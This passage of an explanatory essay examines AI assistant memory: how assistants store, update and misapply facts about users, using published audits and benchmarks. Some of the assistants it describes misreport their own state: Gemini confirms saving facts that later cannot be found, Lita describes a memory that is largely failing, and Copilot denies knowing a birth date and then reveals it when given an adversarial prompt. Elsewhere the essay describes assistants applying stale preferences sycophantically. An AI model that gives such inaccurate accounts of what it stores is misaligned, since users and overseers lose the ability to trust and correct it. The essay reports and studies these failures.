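OpenAI suggests chatting with the model about details missing from the summary. The model's reply depends on what the software retrieves for that question, so it can omit an item that is in the summary or include a detail from an old chat that never appeared there.

In the audit, Claude's answers to the general question "What do you remember about me?" included only 5 attributes, while its page showed 21. Gemini's answers included 14, while its page showed none. The question doesn't specify a topic, so the search for relevant records has little to match against, and a model that aims for a short answer will include only a few highlights.

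Specific questions did much better, but the user has to think of the subject first. She can ask whether an old remark about flying is affecting her travel plans, but she probably never will if she has forgotten the remark.

An indirect prompt can draw out a fact that a specific question does not. Copilot said it had no birth date for one persona, then gave the date in response to an adversarial prompt. When asked whether it remembered a persona's legal name, Replika never gave the name, but it did so in 75% of replies to some indirect prompts. Across all five assistants, with the chats deleted, replies revealed attributes about as often when a task required them (24.5%) as when the question was direct (23.8%).

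Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of its replies to the indirect prompts. These refusals don't show whether the information is stored, so any audit that relies on an assistant's answers will miss some of what it has stored.

An assistant's confirmation that it has saved something isn't reliable either. In the pasted-text conversations, Gemini acknowledged saving 82.3% of the facts on average. After the researchers deleted the chats, they could find only 44.6% of the attributes by any method. Gemini may have kept the rest only in the chats, in which case deleting the chats also deleted information it had said it saved.

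A year before the audit, Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, asked ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life from all their past interactions. The answer only partly overlapped with her list of saved memories. She suggests that ChatGPT answered by searching her old conversations, while the list held a smaller selection for long-term use. This is one person's informal comparison, but the audit found the same mismatch in ChatGPT under controlled conditions.

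Joshi also repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her reflective questions one at a time. Several entries recording this preference appeared in her saved memories, but ChatGPT still didn't follow it reliably. In the sense used here, ChatGPT did not consistently hold the belief that its page displayed. A user who checks only the page could therefore take "can fly again" as proof that her correction worked. To find out whether it did, she needs to look at what the assistant suggests.

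### What an assistant says about its own memory

Besides listing facts about users, companion chatbots may tell them "I know you" or "talking with you has changed me". In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked such claims against the records of Lita, a companion chatbot they had built. Nine of their colleagues used Lita on Slack for about a month.

Lita had three kinds of long-term memory: facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita was changing. The researchers compared Lita's description of itself with the participants' ratings and with the system's logs, which record every entry the software wrote, merged or discarded.

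Lita stored 253 facts and lost none, as designed. The other two kinds of memory never worked as intended because of a small programming error. When Lita made a new observation, the software was supposed to check whether it repeated an earlier one and, if so, raise the earlier entry's confidence. Entries with high confidence would survive when space ran out. To compare two entries, the software split each into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. Lita's entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match.

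Every entry therefore stayed at its starting confidence of 0.3, and the software had no sensible basis for choosing what to keep. It discarded 296 of 402 observations about users (73.6%). The most talkative participant lost the most, with Lita keeping 12 of 61 observations, compared with 10 of 15 for the participant who talked least.

The participants had no way to notice this. On average, they rated whether Lita remembered past conversations at 66.7% of the way up the scale, and whether it understood their interests at 50%. They were more sceptical of its claims about the relationship. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations, and the average rating for feeling understood was 24.1%.

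These ratings come from an anonymous survey of nine of the researchers' colleagues, so nobody can match a person's rating to what Lita had kept about them. The logs are much stronger evidence. They show that an assistant can talk fluently about its memory while a large part of that memory isn't working, with no sign of the failure in the conversation.

Users of Lita could also type a command to list what Lita currently remembered and inferred about them. The list was more open than a written summary, but it didn't show that most observations had disappeared, or that no entry had ever gained confidence from a second observation. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that designers should report how many entries a system writes, merges and discards. For the user recorded as "does not fly", such a record could show whether the assistant had stored her later remark about flying to Lisbon and then discarded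 it.

Fixing the error would not have shown which notes to merge. When two people independently judged whether one of Lita's notes about itself made another redundant, their agreement was close to chance. A system that condenses hundreds of notes into a short page must make many similar judgements, so two careful designers could produce quite different pages from the same records.

### Beliefs that were never written down

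An assistant can also act on a guess about the user that no record contains. If its notes describe the user as a retired teacher with two grandchildren, the model may treat the user as an older woman even though no entry gives an age or gender. That guess would exist only in the model's activations, so a memory page would not show it.

Researchers can try to display such guesses with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build a probe for age, they collect conversations whose speakers' ages they know and run them through the model. For each conversation they save the activations at one point in the network as a list of numbers, *h*. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make this formula as accurate as possible:

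probability that the user is over 65 = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The product *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on conversations not used to fit the weights, the activations contain information about age. A similar probe for education could give a probability for each level of schooling.

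The 2024 paper *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* turned such probes into a display for users, called TalkTuner. It used an open Llama 2 chat model and probes trained on artificial conversations. A panel beside the chat showed estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updated them as the conversation went on. If the user changed an attribute, the software shifted the model's activations in the direction associated with the new value before the model wrote its next reply.

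In a study with 19 participants, people appreciated seeing these estimates, and the panel helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. For example, if a user changes only the model's estimate of her income and gets different travel advice, she has good reason to suspect that the model was basing its advice on its estimate of what she could afford.

*How High Is 0.6?* more recently found that wording alone predicts these attributes almost as well, which makes the percentages on such a panel harder to interpret. A probe may pick up clues from the user's text that the model encodes but doesn't use. If the panel shows "university education: 80%", someone reading the user's messages might have made the same estimate from their vocabulary, and the model may not be treating the user as a graduate.

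Changing the activations is a better test because it shows whether the model's answers change in response. But an artificial change can affect a reply even if the model would not otherwise have relied on that information. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* starts with something the model has produced and traces which of its internal units contributed to it. In the gym example, that means tracing what led the model to the gender it filled in. This is closer to what a user would want to know about a strange answer, though it takes a researcher with access to the model to do it.

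A probe also detects only the attributes its builders trained it to detect. TalkTuner covered four broad attributes, and each needed its own labelled examples. Nobody is likely to train a probe for "does not fly", so the panel would be little help to a user whose problem is a single unusual restriction. The memory pages of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude show no estimates of this kind.

The user also cannot delete such a guess, because the model forms it again whenever it receives text that suggests it. If she removed an entry that gives her age, the notes about retirement and grandchildren would remain, and the model could make the same estimate the next time it used them. She could add her real age or tell the assistant not to assume one, but to remove the basis for the guess, she would have to delete the notes about her grandchildren too.

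## How do wrong and outdated beliefs get stored?

Unlike a guess in the model's activations, a stored note has a definite origin: the system wrote down something from a conversation, usually without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's saved memories and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a request from the user.

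The entries came from 80 regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States, who requested copies of their data under EU law and donated them to research. The files log each call to "bio", the tool that wrote saved memories, so the researchers could match every entry with the message that triggered it. In the 1,058 conversations that produced entries, about one message in eleven led to an entry.

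Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching the messages for words such as "remember", "note that" and "save". The words they list are English, and 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed as many as it found, ChatGPT would still have initiated more than 90% of the entries.

About half the entries (52%) contained what the researchers call psychological information, such as a wish, a plan, a feeling or an opinion. GPT-4o labelled the entries, and on a sample its labels matched those of two of the researchers 93% of the time. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded a desire. Dash and colleagues regard desires as fairly durable. Some are, but a wish mentioned in one conversation may be gone a week later, and people rarely say that they have stopped wanting something.

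### One request becomes a lasting preference

A reporter asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. According to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), the chatbot has remembered ever since that the reporter doesn't care for lentils. The reporter may dislike lentils, but could also have made the request because the shop had run out or a dinner guest couldn't eat them.

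The system made the same mistake with "Does not fly", storing a temporary state as a permanent one. This also happened with the traveller in OpenAI's example, who kept getting suggestions for Singapore after going home, even though the original request was for dinner "tonight".

A system can also mistake a question or request for an interest. One participant in the ChatGPT study asked what a sentence by Schopenhauer meant, and ChatGPT recorded that the user was "exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject". Another wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", which ChatGPT recorded as "User likes Nirvana." But someone might send the same messages to finish an essay or choose a birthday present.

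### Text that was never about the user

When people test an assistant, they type things they don't mean. Gemini, for example, confused the experiments of TechRadar's reviewer with his real interests. Jokes can be misread in the same way. If our traveller writes "I'd rather swim to Lisbon than use that airline again", she is complaining about one airline, but a system that collects preferences could take it as further evidence that she doesn't fly.

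Fiction is another source of false facts. A participant in the ChatGPT study asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting" than travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT stored that this person's occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The paper masks the name, but the request reads like an edit to an invented character. ChatGPT also seems to have made up the new job, since the message didn't mention fashion. If the character shared the user's first name, ChatGPT could easily treat the job as the user's in a later conversation.

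An agent can store another person's details from an uploaded file as the user's. One participant asked for a cover letter and attached a file, and ChatGPT saved a full name as the user's own. The name was probably right, because most people write cover letters for themselves. But someone helping her brother apply for a job would send much the same message with his CV attached, and ChatGPT might then store his name and work history as hers. Jarin and colleagues point out that several people may also share one account, in which case even true statements that begin with "I" can be about different people.

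Pasted text can contain instructions as well as facts. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, most assistants stored more when the text included a cue such as "remember".

A memory entry separated from its conversation doesn't show where it came from. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, it told users that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". Dash and colleagues could trace the entries only because they had the logs. A user who saw "likes Nirvana" in her list could not easily find out that it came from a search for a present.

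### Faithful to the conversation, false of the person

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. That figure is the average share of each entry's words that also appeared in the user's whole history, so it measures word overlap, not accuracy. When the researchers compared entries with only the message that triggered them, the average was 47%.

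Matching words can't establish matching meaning, since every word of "likes to fly" also appears in "nobody in my family likes to fly". The whole history also included earlier memory entries, so a mistake ChatGPT had already stored could count as support for a new entry that repeated it.

A second test dealt with meaning. GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and judged how well the history supported it:

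| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two of the researchers checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with GPT-4o on about 94% of them. The last two rows total about 185 entries. Some of those may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files and so couldn't confirm details such as the name in the cover letter.

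Both tests compare an entry with a conversation, so neither can show whether the entry is true of the person now. One participant, who was building a model of a political system, wrote that they had reverted the Senate's power to dissolve the House. ChatGPT stored this almost word for word, and GPT-4o gave it the top mark. The entry would keep that mark even if the participant restored the power the next day.

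The results are good evidence that ChatGPT rarely made up entries from nothing. They don't measure how many entries were true of the participants, a number that would change from month to month. They also cover the older list of saved memories, not the background summary that OpenAI introduced in June 2026.

### The assistant's suggestion becomes the user's decision

Memory systems sometimes store an assistant's suggestion as the user's preference. In one test, an assistant suggested that a user choose audiobooks read by their authors over those read by celebrities. The user replied by asking when her passport would expire. LangMem, a program that extracts memories from conversations, recorded that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and that she had chosen one. All four models tested with this memory then followed the supposed preference when they bought her next audiobook.

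The test comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, for example that it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Each scenario has five versions:

- The user accepts the arrangement in general.
- She ignores it and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans.
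- She accepts it only for invitations from her painting class.
- She accepts it, then later tells the assistant to ask her first.
- The assistant never proposes it.

The researchers spread the scenarios over simulated histories of 18 sessions, covering two to five months, for ten invented users. This gave 800 test cases, each ending in a request that the arrangement might apply to, such as an invitation from a colleague.

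They also ran the histories through two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two language models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash. Afterwards they inspected what the agents had stored:

| | Ignored proposals stored | Of those, recorded as fact | Revised arrangements kept in their old form | Scope limits kept, among stored arrangements that had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | 27% | 73% |
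| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 47% | 59% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 1% | 4% |

The figures of 86% to 100% cover only the ignored proposals that an agent stored. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all ignored proposals that agents stored as fact, which ranges from 19% for Hermes with DeepSeek to 63% for Hermes with Qwen.

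OpenJarvis stored ignored proposals about as often as accepted ones (41% against 41% with Qwen, 29% against 28% with DeepSeek). OpenJarvis extracts facts one turn at a time and has no explicit way to represent acceptance or scope, which probably also explains why it lost nearly all the limits in users' instructions. For example, "Accept invitations from my painting class" would become "accept invitations". Hermes reviews its memory after each session and kept most of the limits, but it often failed to replace arrangements the user had changed.

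The conversations were artificial, and OpenJarvis's memory is off by default, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens to real users. DeepSeek-Flash also inspected the memories, but the researchers' human check of memory inspection covered a different model, GPT-5-mini.

Users often go along with an assistant's proposal without explicitly accepting it, so their silence could be read as consent. Chen and colleagues looked at 395 proposals that assistants made in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly accepted only 7% of them, carried on with the proposed activity in 41% of cases, and neither acknowledged the proposal nor built on it in 24%. An agent that waited for a clear "yes" would therefore have to ask a lot of questions. But carrying on with a task today doesn't settle how the agent should handle it next year, and asking a question, such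 as one about grass stains, doesn't mean the user has agreed to anything.

Memory systems differ widely in how they handle a user's silence. A smaller test with 40 scenarios measured how often the stored memory presented a proposal as a general preference of the user. When the user did not respond, LangMem did so in 77% of the memories it kept, Mem0 in 10% and MemOS in 2%. When the user explicitly accepted, the figures were 84%, 83% and 57%. Mem0 therefore distinguished agreement from silence fairly well, while LangMem hardly did. MemOS rarely invented a preference but often failed to record a real one.

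### Beliefs without an end date

The OpenAI FAQ that Thurrott quoted gives "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle" as an example of contradictory memories. A runner could truthfully say both in the same month. They clash only because a list of saved memories presents each one as true today, without a start or end date.

Simple rules don't solve this. If the system always trusts the newer entry, the sprained ankle could keep the runner on gentle walks long after it has healed. Deleting the marathon entry as outdated would lose a goal she may return to in six weeks. Refusing to store temporary facts doesn't work either, because this month's training plan has to take the ankle into account. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's rules for saved memories excluded short-lived facts unless the user asked for them.

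What the system needs to know is when each statement will stop being true, and how it could find out:

| What the user said | When it stops being true | What could tell the system |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to Singapore in July" | When the trip is over | The calendar, if the plans hold |
| "I'm training for a marathon" | On race day, or when she gives up | The race date, or a remark from her |
| "I sprained my ankle" | When it heals | A typical recovery time, or a remark from her |
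| "I'm avoiding flights while I recover" | When she can safely fly again | A remark from her, or a new flight booking |

### What background updating repairs and what it can break

Background updating works best when a date is enough to show that an entry is outdated, as when ChatGPT rewrites the July trip to Singapore in the past tense. It can also combine evidence from several chats. If the runner later mentions a ten-mile run, a background process can infer that her ankle has healed. The old list would have kept the entry until someone changed it. Similarly, the traveller's remark about her flight to Lisbon could lead the process to correct "does not fly".

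All these repairs depend on something the system can observe. If she recovers and never mentions flying again, nothing prompts a change. The system could assume that recovery from ear surgery takes a few months, but only if it had kept the surgery in the record.

Updating can also introduce errors. If our traveller cancels her trip to Singapore without telling ChatGPT, the updated memory records a trip she never took. The old entry, "going to Singapore in July", would at least have looked outdated by August, but "went to Singapore" looks like an established fact.

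An agent can also lose a true belief. According to OpenAI's help page, information from chat history can change as ChatGPT updates "what is most useful to remember". Some users have objected to this on OpenAI's forum. In *Memory Summary Cannot Replace Saved Memories for Power Users and Business Workspaces*, a user complains that a summary can leave out details or treat something as less relevant. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user who had relied on the old list to configure ChatGPT calls the change "really disruptive". These are individual complaints, but they point to a real drawback of automatic updating for people who want an instruction kept exactly as written.

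Repeated rewriting can damage an agent's memory even when every source is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. They had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. By the tenth round of revisions, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When each update drew on all the puzzles at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds. In ten repeat runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy with the continually revised lessons fell from 55% after the first round to 39% after the tenth. Without memory, accuracy was 59%.

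The researchers found that the model grouped cases that didn't belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Early mistakes could then shape later revisions. The lessons were about puzzles rather than people, so the results don't give an error rate for ChatGPT's summary, but a profile could fail in similar ways. One revision might shorten "avoiding flights while recovering from ear surgery" to "avoiding flights", and the next might change that to "prefers trains".

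The risk to a user's profile may therefore depend on whether each revision goes back to the original conversations or only edits the last summary. If that summary left out the surgery, the system can recover it only from the conversations. OpenAI's announcement of dreaming doesn't explain how much each new version relies on the one before.

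## How does a wrong belief remove options without the user noticing?

By October the traveller's ear has healed, but her assistant's memory store still contains "does not fly". She asks for a plan to visit her sister. The assistant finds three trains and offers to book one. Everything in the answer is true, so she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

The belief could have removed the flights when the assistant wrote its search query, filtered the results, ranked them, or chose which ones to mention. Removing them early is harder to undo, because later steps only work with the options that are left.

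### From the search query to the finished answer

A belief can shape a web search before the assistant has any results. Goodwin's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* quotes OpenAI's explanation from April 2025. If a user asks "what are some restaurants near me that I'd like", and ChatGPT remembers that she is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". That is a better query as long as both facts are true. If she has moved to Boston, the search is unlikely to return any Boston restaurants, and ranking the results can't add them. Similarly, an assistant that searches only for trains won't get any flights in its results.

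Agents that search a catalogue can often also set exact filters. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), the search tool accepts a free-text query, which ranks products by similarity, and an optional list of required values, which removes every product that doesn't match. According to the tool's description, the agent should not add filters that the user hasn't clearly implied. It's unclear how that rule should apply to memory, since the traveller implied "no flights" in March but not in her October request.

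An agent can also rule out options before it has the relevant facts. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on booking tasks with six options each. In 46% of its test situations, the attribute the user requires appears only on an option's details page, so an agent that judges from the results list can't tell which options qualify.

Unlike a filter, a belief that only lowers an option's rank leaves the user able to choose it. In OpenAI's example of planning a trip to Singapore, the answer without memory suggests a hawker centre, a hall of food stalls, for the first evening. The answer with memory reflects the user's dislike of cramped seating and puts hawker centres last of five suggestions, adding that they are worth visiting off-peak. The same answer calls air conditioning a "hard gate" for the hotel, so it treats that preference as a filter.

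Finally, the model selects what to mention, and it may apply a preference here that it would reject if asked about it separately. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave models stored preferences, some of which didn't suit the task or the recipient. When asked only which preferences applied, Gemma-4-31B-it ruled out 99% of the unsuitable ones in one test set. But when it wrote the reply, a judge model gave the reply 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly it reflected those same unsuitable preferences.

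Jang and colleagues found that telling a model it would have to write an answer next made it more inclined to apply a preference. The model could still largely tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, but it set a lower bar for using them. Their tests weren't about travel options, but the results suggest that an assistant could agree that an old flight restriction is irrelevant and still leave out flights.

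### How much the missing options are worth

The loss to the user is the value of the best option in the full option set minus the value of the best option left after filtering:

loss = max *v*(*x*) over all options − max *v*(*x*) over the remaining options

Here *v*(*x*) is how much option *x* is worth to her today.

Suppose there are 40 reasonable itineraries to her sister's city, and 31 of them need a flight. The assistant's wrong belief rules those out, leaving nine, and it shows her three. On a ten-point scale, the best itinerary overall is a flight worth 9. The best remaining one is a train worth 6, which is on the shortlist, so even if she picks it, she ends up 3 points worse off than with the flight.

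The number of options removed is a poor measure of the loss. If her sister lived two hours away by rail and the best itinerary were a train worth 9, the same filter would remove the same 31 flights and leave her no worse off. The filter was also harmless during her recovery, because she couldn't have flown. A belief can therefore be harmless for months and then start to do harm, even though the record hasn't changed.

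She sees the train worth 6 but not the flight worth 9, so she can't work out the loss from the answer. She can lose more if the assistant ranks the nine trains badly and leaves the best one off the shortlist.

### A hard filter or a lower rank

A ranking penalty subtracts points from flights instead of removing them. Suppose the best flight is worth 9 points, the three best trains are worth 6, 5.5 and 4, and the user sees a shortlist of three. With a penalty of 2 points, the flight scores 7 and still comes first. With a penalty of 4, it scores 5 and comes third. With a penalty of 6, it scores 3 and drops off the shortlist, so the user sees the same answer as with a hard filter.

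Basing the penalty on the assistant's confidence doesn't necessarily help. Suppose there is a 20% chance that "does not fly" is wrong, and a flight is worth nothing to someone who can't take it. The best flight then has an expected value of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, well below all three trains. If the assistant has to book without consulting her, it should book a train.

If she is choosing from a list, though, adding the flight gives a 20% chance of raising her best choice from 6 to 9, an average gain of 0.6. The third train adds nothing if she would pick the best train anyway. So a shortlist should include some options that would be good if the assistant were wrong about her, even if they score poorly on their own.

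A hard filter still makes sense when a mistake could do harm. For a person with a severe nut allergy, moving a dish with nuts from first place to third isn't enough.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The assistant could also ask, "Are you still avoiding flights?" The expected benefit is the chance that the belief is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is:

0.2 × 3 = 0.6

If answering loses her 0.1 points on the same scale, the question is well worth asking. It would be worth asking whenever the chance of error is above about 3%, since 0.1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.033. If the error would lose her only 0.3 points, the benefit of asking would be 0.06, and the assistant should not ask. The calculation assumes that she answers correctly and that the assistant then includes flights.

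An assistant that searched only for trains can't do this calculation, because its results don't include the flight worth 9. It would have to run at least one search without the belief to measure how much worse off the belief leaves the user. This is a good reason to keep uncertain beliefs out of the first query, even if the assistant uses them later to rank the results.

Showing her an option may be easier than asking an abstract question. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), agents revise a set of travel conditions that should admit every itinerary the user would accept and exclude the rest. They can ask about the user's preferences, or show one or two itineraries and ask for feedback. If the assistant showed her a single flight beside two trains, she could compare the actual times and prices, and it would learn more from her reaction than from a yes or no.

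### How a wrong belief gains false support

The traveller books a train because the assistant showed her only trains. If the assistant counts the booking as evidence that she prefers trains, it becomes more confident in a belief that its own filtering produced.

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that she doesn't fly. Someone who doesn't fly will certainly choose a train. Someone willing to fly, given a choice of both, picks a train 30% of the time. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how likely it made the choice. A naive update gives:

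(0.7 × 1) ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.7 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.89

The mistake is the 0.3 chance of picking a train, which applies only when flights are on offer. With nothing but trains on the list, a traveller willing to fly also takes a train, assuming that she makes the trip at all:

(0.7 × 1) ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7

The booking gave the assistant no evidence about whether she flies. If the assistant repeats the naive update after each of two more trips, its confidence rises to about 0.96 and then 0.99. By then the expected benefit of asking her has fallen to about 0.03, less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the assistant would also conclude that it no longer needs to check.

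To avoid this, the memory store would have to record what the assistant offered as well as what she chose. "Booked a train; no flights shown" supports a different conclusion from "booked a train".

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns more broadly that a system that learns which perspectives a user prefers may keep supplying content that confirms them, and it calls for explicit limits to preserve diversity. Both this argument and the flight calculation describe a possible mechanism. Showing that it occurs would require following users and the agent's memories of them over many rounds of choices, which the experiments below don't do.

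### Old preferences in new answers

In OpenAI's take-out example, a stale belief about the user's location removes every useful option. The user asks for "something for take-out tonight that's still open". With the stale memory, ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests five places or types of food there, starting with McDonald's delivery. With current memory, it places the user in Portola Valley, California, where it is Saturday, and lists five nearby restaurants, none of which appear in the first list.

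OpenAI chose the example to explain its update, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A user would also catch this error at once because the reply names the wrong city, whereas a list of three trains to the right city would give her no sign that anything was wrong.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested how often agents follow a user's past views when they shouldn't, a failure they call memory-induced sycophancy. With the help of GPT-5.5, they built conversations of about ten turns in which a simulated user reveals preferences along the way. The final question gives no hint about which memories to use. The benchmark's five tasks test whether an agent can:

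- answer a factual question without treating a preference as evidence
- keep a preference to the situation where it belongs
- follow evidence that conflicts with a preference
- use a newer preference in place of an older one
- use a valid preference when the user wants a personal answer

The fourth task is most like the flight case. In one example, a user who once disliked music theory has since asked to study chord progressions and song analysis. An agent that still acts on the old dislike will leave out the theory resources she now wants.

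The researchers tested seven memory systems and compared them with giving the model the whole conversation. These are the results on the fourth task for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What the model received | Answers that used the outdated preference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 16.3% | 77.7% |
| NaiveRAG | 22.0% | 78.3% |
| MemoryBank | 22.6% | 74.3% |
| MemGPT | 22.9% | 74.6% |
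| A-Mem | 23.8% | 73.4% |
| SuperMemory | 25.1% | 73.4% |
| Mem0 | 41.4% | 56.9% |
| LightMem | 48.6% | 51.4% |

All seven systems made this model more likely to follow the old preference. The smaller Qwen3-8B followed the old preference in 56% of cases even when given the whole conversation, and three of the systems slightly reduced that figure.

Even when the memory system retrieved the new preference, the model often answered incorrectly. With Qwen3-8B, A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but the model answered only 24% of those correctly. With Mem0, the model was right 53% of the time when it received only the new preference and 26% of the time when it received both. An assistant that stores "can fly again" beside "does not fly" could therefore still plan as if the user doesn't fly.

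In the second task's travel example, a user who normally takes the cheapest transport is now travelling with tired parents, and someone in the group has knee pain. A good answer would suggest a direct or accessible route. On this task, Mem0 cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 79% to 28%, but the share of answers that wrongly followed the old habit rose only from 17% to 21%. Most of the extra errors must have had another cause. Mem0 may have lost details of the current situation.

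The conversations were scripted and short, so these rates don't apply directly to an assistant with years of real chats. But they show that condensed memory can give an old preference more influence than it had in the original conversation.

### Fewer useful suggestions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, come closest to measuring lost options. They combined 50 invented or Reddit-based users with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the roughly 20 suggestions the models gave across all the users and marked which would be useful to each person. They then measured what share of those useful suggestions the models still made when given information about the user.

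The models received a profile with details such as age, job, health and preferences, or records of earlier conversations, or both. The table gives averages over the 13 models, calculated from the published results:

| What the model knew about the user | Share of useful suggestions it made |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 55.0% |
| Profile | 43.5% |
| Both | 39.6% |

With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 fell from 87.4% to 35.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 86.2% to 34.8%. The suggestions that disappeared varied with attributes such as the user's gender, age and physical health, so two people who would benefit from the same advice might not both receive it.

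Asking the models to first consider whether the personal information was necessary recovered only part of the loss. GPT-5.4-mini's score, for example, rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no information about the user.

The size of these effects is less certain than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues also ran a regression on 800 observations, in which profile and memory each had only a modest effect (coefficients of −0.055 and −0.025). If the coefficients are on the same scale as the shares above, they mean drops of 5.5 and 2.5 percentage points, which are hard to reconcile with the main results. In both analyses, personal information reduces the share of useful suggestions.

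The measure also differs from the loss in the flight example. A model could omit 60% of the useful suggestions and still include the best one, and the loss as defined here would then be zero. If it dropped suggestions at random, it would keep the best one only 40% of the time, but personalisation is supposed to do better than chance. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much the omitted suggestions were worth compared with those that remained.

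### Less variety

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from real conversations and asked about a different situation in the same category. One preference was for writing a certain kind of cloud program in Python. A suitable test question would be which programming language to use for some other job, where Python is one of several reasonable answers.

They put each of the 1,000 questions to a model ten times and grouped the answers that would be equally useful to the user. To measure variety they used entropy:

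*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers of the same kind give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two kinds gives 1.

Across six models and five memory systems, entropy was 34.1% lower with memory than without it. With memory, all ten answers were of the same kind for about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% without it. Instructing the models to give diverse answers had little effect.

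When the models received the full conversation history instead of condensed memories, variety hardly changed. Similarly, in MemSyco-Bench, DeepSeek followed outdated preferences least often when it had the whole conversation. Memory systems pick out a preference and put it next to the question, which seems to give it more weight than it had among dozens of other conversations. If so, a short note such as "does not fly" may be especially likely to dominate an answer.

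Lower variety isn't necessarily worse for the user. If she likes Python, she may be happy to get it ten times, and she would normally ask only once. Tan and colleagues used fixed histories, so they couldn't test whether variety keeps shrinking as her choices feed back into memory.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect across different questions about the same interest. It scored the variety of answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores when the answers resembled each other less. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.9 without memory and between 54.0 and 63.3 with the four memory systems tested.

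### Treating a preference as a requirement

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, sort preferences into those an assistant should ignore, those that should support an answer alongside general suggestions, and those that should dominate it. They call it a "filter bubble" error when an assistant gives only suggestions that match a preference, even though general ones would also be appropriate. In their example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help her sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

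People correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while the four models tested did so 6% to 38% of the time. Filter-bubble errors were common in the models' written answers, and the models rarely failed to use a relevant preference.

Jang and colleagues used the same dataset with newer models and a simpler choice between applying and suppressing each preference. The models correctly chose to suppress 72% to 81% of the explicitly stated preferences that didn't apply, but still used many of them in their answers. The newer models may be better at this task, or the simpler choice may have made it easier. Either way, better judgement about preferences hasn't reliably led to better answers.

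### Why most filtering is welcome

People use memory partly to avoid seeing options they would reject. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas doesn't want steak suggested. A longer list of equipment would only make the choice harder for OpenAI's underwater photographer. If the traveller had a lasting fear of flying, an assistant that listed 31 flights with every travel plan would be useless to her.

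Making an assistant generally more cautious about memory can also worsen answers that should be personal. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, it handled conflicts with evidence better in some set-ups, but its scores for those personal answers fell by 13% to 21%. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered those scores by 22% to 46%.

Wang and colleagues also had people rate how useful the answers were. Larger changes in the models' behaviour didn't bring proportional changes in these ratings. But the raters saw finished answers, and a person can rate three good train options highly without knowing there was a better flight.

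### Naming the beliefs that excluded options

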